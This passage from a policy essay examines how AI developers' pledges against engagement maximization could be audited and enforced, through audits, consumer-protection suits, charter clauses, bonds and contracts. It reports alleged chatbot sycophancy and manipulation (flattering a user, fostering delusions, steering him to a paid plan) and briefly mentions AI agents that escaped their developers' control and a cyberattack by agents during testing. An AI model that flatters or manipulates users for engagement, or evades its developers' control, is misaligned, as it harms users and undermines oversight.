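The first audits, published in 2024, partly confirmed this concern. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures and paperwork when assessing how platforms handled risks to society. Only FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached negative conclusions on these duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and replaced the firm with BDO, which withheld its opinion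 on matters under investigation. TikTok's auditor had also withheld its opinion on such matters in the first round, so the audit did not assess how TikTok handled these risks while the Commission was investigating its addictive design.

According to Compact, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained some negative conclusions. But *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) criticizes auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or assess the risks of recommendation systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. An auditor who avoids such judgements could confirm that a developer has a policy on engagement without finding out whether anyone follows it.

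### An audit that could check the promise

Audits of AI developers could keep the European rules on access but change who controls the auditor. A public body would choose the auditor for a fixed term and pay the fee from a charge on developers, so a company could not dismiss an auditor for criticizing it. Meta's settlement partly limits the company's control, because the states must agree to the choice of auditor.

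Before each release, the developer would record which versions it had considered, how they scored, how much weight each measure carried and why it chose the version it did. It would give the auditor a dated copy so that nobody could rewrite the reasons later. The record would include abandoned versions and notification changes, because a record of launched changes alone would have missed Facebook's stronger filter for objectionable posts, which never launched.

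The auditor would then pick decisions at random. If a developer made 200 decisions in a year and ten broke its promise, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of the ten about 81% of the time. If only one decision broke the promise, the chance of finding it would fall to 15%. Because sampling is more likely to detect repeated breaches than a single important one, the auditor should examine every major model release and sample only the smaller changes.

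For each decision, the auditor could recalculate the result without the engagement measures. In the example with versions A and B, removing return visits makes A the winner, and the developer would have to justify releasing B. A manager could still choose the more engaging version and record a false reason. Interviews with randomly chosen staff would make that riskier, particularly if the law protected employees who reported it.

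The published report should state how many decisions the auditor examined, how often the recalculation changed which option won, and which records the company refused to provide. If the report stayed confidential, as Meta's audit reports apparently will, users would have to trust the auditor as well as the company.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reason not to publish everything, because rivals could copy a successful combination of reward signals and people trying to manipulate a model could learn what it responds to. But an auditor can see the exact weight of each signal under a duty of confidentiality while the public sees a range, such as "return visits counted for less than 5%". The public body should settle disputes about what stays secret, because a company could otherwise call any embarrassing figure a trade secret. Small developers would struggle to afford an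 annual audit, which is a reason to start with the largest services, as the EU did.

Privacy is less of an obstacle to checking release decisions, since records of those decisions need little personal information. A developer can calculate how use is distributed across users from only the times at which people used the product. It should publish that distribution for groups large enough to hide individuals, because the heaviest users may be few and easy to identify.

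Finding out what heavy users talk about is more intrusive. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion by having software label conversations without anyone reading them and storing only the labels. Such software makes mistakes, and the researchers warn that checking each message separately can produce more false alarms in long conversations, which matter most here. An auditor could measure the error rate by reading a sample of conversations from users who agreed to share them, although people with the most private conversations would probably be least likely to agree.

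## Legal penalties, company structures and business models

An auditor's finding deters a developer only if it has bad consequences for the developer. Those consequences could come from existing law, the people who control the company, or a penalty that the developer sets up in advance.

### What deception law covers

Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal rule. Under the federal standard, a company deceives people if it says something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. OpenAI wasn't legally required to write "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but it could be liable if that statement wasn't true.

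On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their states' consumer-protection laws. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), but each state sued in its own courts. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) gives some of the reasons. Iowa's attorney general wanted to use her state's consumer fraud law, and Nebraska's wanted Nebraskan parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of more than 150 bills had not had a committee vote.

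The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, and "trustworthy and reliable", while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people harm themselves or others. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

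The suits also cite OpenAI's nonprofit status, the age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Bernard and Hendrix do not list the pledge on time spent among the statements the suits challenge, so a win for the states may not settle whether anyone can enforce that pledge.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for teenagers and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT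 hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

If that average is right, most teenagers spend far less time each day on ChatGPT than on TikTok. But a small group could still be very heavy users. OpenAI, like Facebook in 2018, released a figure for time spent when doing so helped its case.

The version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August may give the company a better defence. All of the states' allegations may concern events before its release, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answered that it was far from clear that the new version was less dangerous, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

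### Florida's claim about prolonged use

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, partly over engagement. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" among the practices it calls unfair. Under Florida law, a practice can be unfair because it is unethical or substantially injures consumers, even if the company said nothing false. Texas has since sued too, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

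Florida alleges that OpenAI profits from long conversations because they supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT allegedly told Brooks that he needed a paid plan to develop his theory, and he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

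These figures don't show why OpenAI released the model. In a private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement", but the model's replies alone can't prove that either.

Investigators can get better evidence by subpoena. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. If OpenAI has chosen a model because it lengthened sessions, such a subpoena could uncover the record of that choice. The public might still wait years to see it, as it did with Meta's and TikTok's documents.

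### How large a fine could be

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The fine would depend on what a court counts as one violation. OpenAI would owe up to $10,000 if a false pledge on a website were a single violation, but up to $10 billion if the pledge misled a million Floridians and each counted separately.

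Florida would need 25,000 violations to reach the $250 million that would deter the imaginary firm from its $50 million breach. Oregon sued in November and is seeking $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). A penalty of that size would deter the same breach even if the chance of paying were 2.5% instead of 20%. But Oregon is suing over harm to children and false assurances to parents, and a court may award much less.

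Private groups, as well as attorneys general, may be able to enforce such promises. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The case concerns AI agents that escaped their developers' control, but a consumer group could try using the same law against a false promise about engagement. It would first have to show that it had lost money or property, which is hard for a group that merely disapproves of a chatbot.

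### Why saying less is safer

A company can't deceive people about engagement if it never mentions it. Meta's researchers wrote in a paper that the goal of their character chatbots was to raise engagement, so nobody can accuse them of hiding that goal there. OpenAI took on a legal risk by saying that it does not optimize for time spent.

Vague wording reduces the legal risk because American courts often treat general praise as "puffery", meaning claims too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for would be very hard to disprove. A cautious lawyer would prefer this statement to the January pledge, although the pledge is more useful to the public.

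Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI and gave it only 1% to 2%. Florida can compare the promise with what happened because OpenAI named a number. A promise to "invest heavily in safety" would have given the state little to compare.

Vague promises still carry some legal risk, since the states have sued over words as vague as "safe" and "trustworthy". But the states can point to deaths and serious injuries. Someone who chatted for an extra 20 minutes each evening because a chatbot ended its replies with a tempting line would find it much harder to build a case on a vague promise.

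Unfairness claims like Florida's don't depend on a promise, so they reduce the advantage of staying silent. A law could address the problem more directly by requiring every large developer to state publicly whether it uses engagement measures in training or in choosing which model to release. Refusing to answer would break the law, and a false answer would be deceptive. The law could also reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reported its own breach, which would make a precise promise less risky for an honest company.

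### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Directors could enforce a promise without waiting for a court. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each gives unusual powers to people other than ordinary shareholders.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of them and can remove them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority |
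| Who controls other shareholder votes | No single investor had a majority after the 2025 restructuring | The founders, through a share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
| Who can sue over the public purpose | Large shareholders; attorneys general can act against the foundation as a charity | Shareholders with enough stock |
| Who can change the rules | The company and the foundation, with notice to state officials of major changes | Shareholders can amend the trust's powers |
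| Published powers that mention engagement | None | None |

Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from growth than ordinary directors because they may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their votes. These arrangements make it harder for outside investors to force Anthropic to sell ads, but they don't bind the founders or trustees to a promise they no longer believe in. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of Meta's votes, and he used his authority both to restrain engagement and to limit that restraint.

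The OpenAI Foundation's power to remove directors is formally stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, since it covers the whole board. But OpenAI's recent history shows that such a power can have little effect. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. According to Florida's complaint, Microsoft then hired him and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI reinstated Altman and replaced the board. A future board would think hard before dismissing a chief executive over a change as small as making notifications more insistent.

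Outsiders have few rights under public benefit corporation law. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of stock. A campaign group with rich supporters could buy that much Anthropic stock. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint, and because it is unlisted, shareholders would need a 2% stake costing more than $17 billion. If shareholders did sue, the directors would need only show that they balanced the competing interests reasonably, and they could argue that a popular chatbot benefits humanity.

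OpenAI's nonprofit parent gives state officials another way to intervene. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the company's restructuring for a year and a half. His *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says he won concessions to protect charitable assets and put safety first. In November 2026 he sued the foundation and the company over a cyberattack by AI agents during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Bonta has shown that he will act on safety, but a flattering model or a daily notification would be a safety matter only if it did serious harm.

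### Etsy's certificate and OpenAI's investors

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how a public commitment can lapse after investors grow impatient. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in 2015. Two years later its shares were trading below their original price, and a hedge fund called for changes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff.

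Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certificate. It declined and let the certificate lapse at the end of 2017.

Etsy's investors had a reasonable case, because the company's costs were high and its business later did much better. The certificate also did not cover engagement. But Etsy could simply let the certificate expire, without having to repeal a rule or persuade a regulator to release it.

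The founders' votes would protect Anthropic from a hedge fund that bought its shares, and the foundation's power over directors would help protect OpenAI. Neither arrangement removes the pressure to please investors when a company needs more money. According to Florida's complaint, half of the Japanese company SoftBank's $40 billion investment in OpenAI depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's oversight, but kept it after negotiating with state officials.

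### A charter clause

A company could write its promise into its charter, the document that sets out its basic rules. The clause could say: "The company will not use session length, message counts or predicted return visits as rewards in training its consumer chatbot, or as reasons to release a version of it." This would give directors a definite rule to follow, which a general public purpose does not.

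Changing a Delaware charter normally requires the board's approval and a majority of the voting power. At Anthropic, the founders could make a change if the board agreed. If the charter required two-thirds, they would also need about a third of the remaining votes. A better safeguard would be to issue a consumer organization a single share that carries no right to profits but lets it veto any change to the clause. As a shareholder, the organization could also go to court if the company broke the clause.

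The organization would need to see the auditor's reports to find out about a breach. It would also need secure funding from other sources, because if it relied on the developer's donations, it might find reasons to agree to a change.

### A bond that an auditor can trigger

A developer that sells advertising could post a bond in advance by depositing 30% of the previous year's advertising revenue with a trustee. That is slightly more than the 25% needed to deter a breach that would raise revenue by 5% and have a 20% chance of costing the company the bond. At ChatGPT's August 2026 advertising revenue rate of $1 billion a year, the bond would be $300 million. If that revenue grew to $10 billion, the bond would rise to $3 billion, in proportion to the gain from a breach.

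A $300 million bond would cost even an honest developer $18 million a year if the trustee's investments earned 4% a year and the company could have earned 10% on the money. That cost also makes the bond better evidence of sincerity than a blog post.

An auditor might hesitate to report a minor breach if the only penalty were $300 million. The agreement could set smaller penalties for late or missing records and reserve the full amount for releasing a model because people used it more. An independent arbitrator would hear appeals. The company would have to refill the bond after any penalty and give two years' notice before ending the arrangement.

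The money should go to someone who wouldn't accept a smaller payment to cancel the bond. Dividing $300 million among 1.2 billion users would give each 25 cents, so a fixed list of research charities might be more practical. Paying the states would give officials a useful incentive to look for breaches, but also an incentive to see breaches that aren't there.

A bond would still work against a company close to bankruptcy if the trust kept the money out of creditors' reach. But American courts often refuse to enforce contractual payments that punish a breach instead of compensating for it, and a company that had just lost $300 million would certainly challenge the bond on those grounds. A bond required by statute or court order would be safer than a purely private one.

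### Pay and users' contracts

A developer could also ban staff bonuses tied to daily users, return visits or time spent, and reclaim bonuses after a breach. This would address OpenAI's goal of increasing daily users by 5% only if the ban also covered team goals, since people work towards targets even without a bonus.

Shares are a bigger problem than bonuses. If an executive owns $100 million of stock and a more engaging chatbot would raise its price by 2%, the executive gains $2 million regardless of the bonus plan. Paying in cash would remove this incentive, but few AI companies could recruit that way. Requiring executives to hold shares for five or ten years would at least make them care about users who leave later. For Anthropic, the ban would have to cover only the consumer chatbot, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use.

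If a developer put its promise in its terms of service, users could sue it for breach of contract. The terms could entitle every subscriber to a month's refund if an auditor found a breach. With 15 million subscribers paying $20 a month, the refund would cost $300 million. Free users are the ones who see the ads, but they have no fee to recover, so the contract would have to promise them a fixed sum.

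Such a contract would achieve little if users had to prove a breach themselves. Many American companies also require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator, which hardly anyone would do for $20. The refund should therefore be automatic. The promise should also remain in force for a year after the company announces any change to its terms, so that the company can't drop the promise and release a more engaging model the next day.

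### A pledge that depends on rivals

A developer may be willing to show restraint only if its competitors do the same. Suppose that giving up engagement maximization would cost a company $100 million a year if it acted alone, including $60 million in revenue lost to its main rival, but only $40 million if the rival gave it up too. If the company expects restraint to save it $70 million in lawsuits and lost goodwill, it would expect to lose $30 million by acting alone and gain $30 million if both companies acted, so it would benefit from committing to restraint on the condition that its rival does too.

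If restraint were worth only $30 million to the company, it would refuse even if its rival agreed. Making its promise conditional on the rival's would protect the company from losing customers to competitors, but not from losing the revenue that the whole industry gives up. Each company would also do best if its rival stopped maximizing engagement while it secretly continued, so each would want an auditor to check the other.

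Antitrust law makes it risky for competing developers to make such a pledge together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to make products more attractive could qualify. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

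American broadcasters offer a closer comparison. Their trade association's voluntary code limited how many minutes of commercials a television station could show each hour. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the limits, which viewers may well have liked, raised the price of advertising. After a court ruled against part of the code in 1982, the association agreed to drop its advertising limits.

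AI developers could argue that a joint pledge against manipulative design improves competition, because users can't easily tell which products are manipulating them. A court might agree, particularly if the pledge didn't restrict prices or features. But few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to find out, and even a public offer to avoid manipulative design if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude.

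A law avoids the problem because the companies would be obeying the government, not an agreement with each other. They are allowed to lobby for the law together. Congress can also exempt particular kinds of cooperation, as it did in 1990 when it gave television companies three years to agree on standards for violent programmes. A court order can work similarly if each company settles separately with the government, as Meta did. OpenAI's call for industry-wide rules is therefore a reasonable response to its lawsuits, but also a convenient one while no such federal rules exist.

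| Method | Precise? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Who enforces it | How hard to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | As precise as the company's own words | After a leak or subpoena | Anything from $10,000 to billions | Attorneys general and some private plaintiffs | The law is hard to repeal, but the promise is easy to withdraw |
| Current company structures | No | Rarely | Directors could lose their seats | Foundation, trust or shareholders | Moderately hard |
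| Charter clause with an outside veto | Yes | With an audit | A court order | The outside shareholder | Hard |
| Bond | Yes | With an audit | Set in advance | Trustee | Two years' notice |
| Pay rule | Partly | For top executives | Lost bonuses | Board | Easy |
| Users' contract | Yes | With an audit | Refunds | Users | A year's notice |
| Law covering all rivals | If well drafted | With an audit | Fines | Regulator or court | Hard |

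A company could combine a charter clause with a bond without waiting for its rivals or Congress. All the methods require someone to gain access to the company's records, except the pay rule when it applies to top staff.

### What restraint could cost users

One objection to these methods is that advertising pays for people who can't afford a subscription. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites internal documents projecting that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, so the company needs revenue. But none of these methods bans ads. If keeping its pledge cost OpenAI 5% of its advertising revenue, it would lose $50 million a year at the August rate, or about four cents per weekly user. The objection is weak at that scale, but it would become much stronger if the advertising business succeeded. If advertising grew to $100 billion, the same 5% would be $5 billion,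 which could pay for a lot of computing for free users.

Adults may also want a chatbot they enjoy. Someone who spends an evening talking to a witty companion is not necessarily worse off than someone who spends it watching television. A ban on engaging chatbots would insult such people, but the charter clause restricts only the metrics a developer uses. A developer could still make its chatbot funnier because users said afterwards that they were glad of the time. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people set limits below their usual use, which shows that people can use an app for longer than they want to. For a companion chatbot, though, enjoyment may be nearly impossible to separate from the length of conversations. There is probably no need to intervene if a user is still glad of the time a month later.

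Free-speech law is a serious obstacle to only some rules. The US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so states can punish a false promise. A company can also limit itself by contract. Laws that dictate what a chatbot may say or limit how long adults may use it are more vulnerable. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but left open whether that protection extends to algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A rule against rewarding a model for predicted return visits might fall into that unsettled area, but nobody can be confident until a court decides.

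A rigid rule could block useful features too. A chatbot that reminds someone to take their medicine will bring them back every day, and a good language tutor should ask another question. The charter clause would permit both, since it only prohibits releasing a feature in order to increase return visits. A developer would record that it launched the reminder because more patients took their medicine, and the auditor could check the test results. Some managers would still record false reasons, and the auditor would not catch all of them.

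The measures may also become outdated. If Claude or ChatGPT works alone for six hours on a user's accounts, the length of the session is a poor measure of how much of the user's attention it took. A review every two years could replace such measures. To keep developers from using the review to escape their commitments, the old rule should stay in force until the outside shareholder or regulator accepts a new one.
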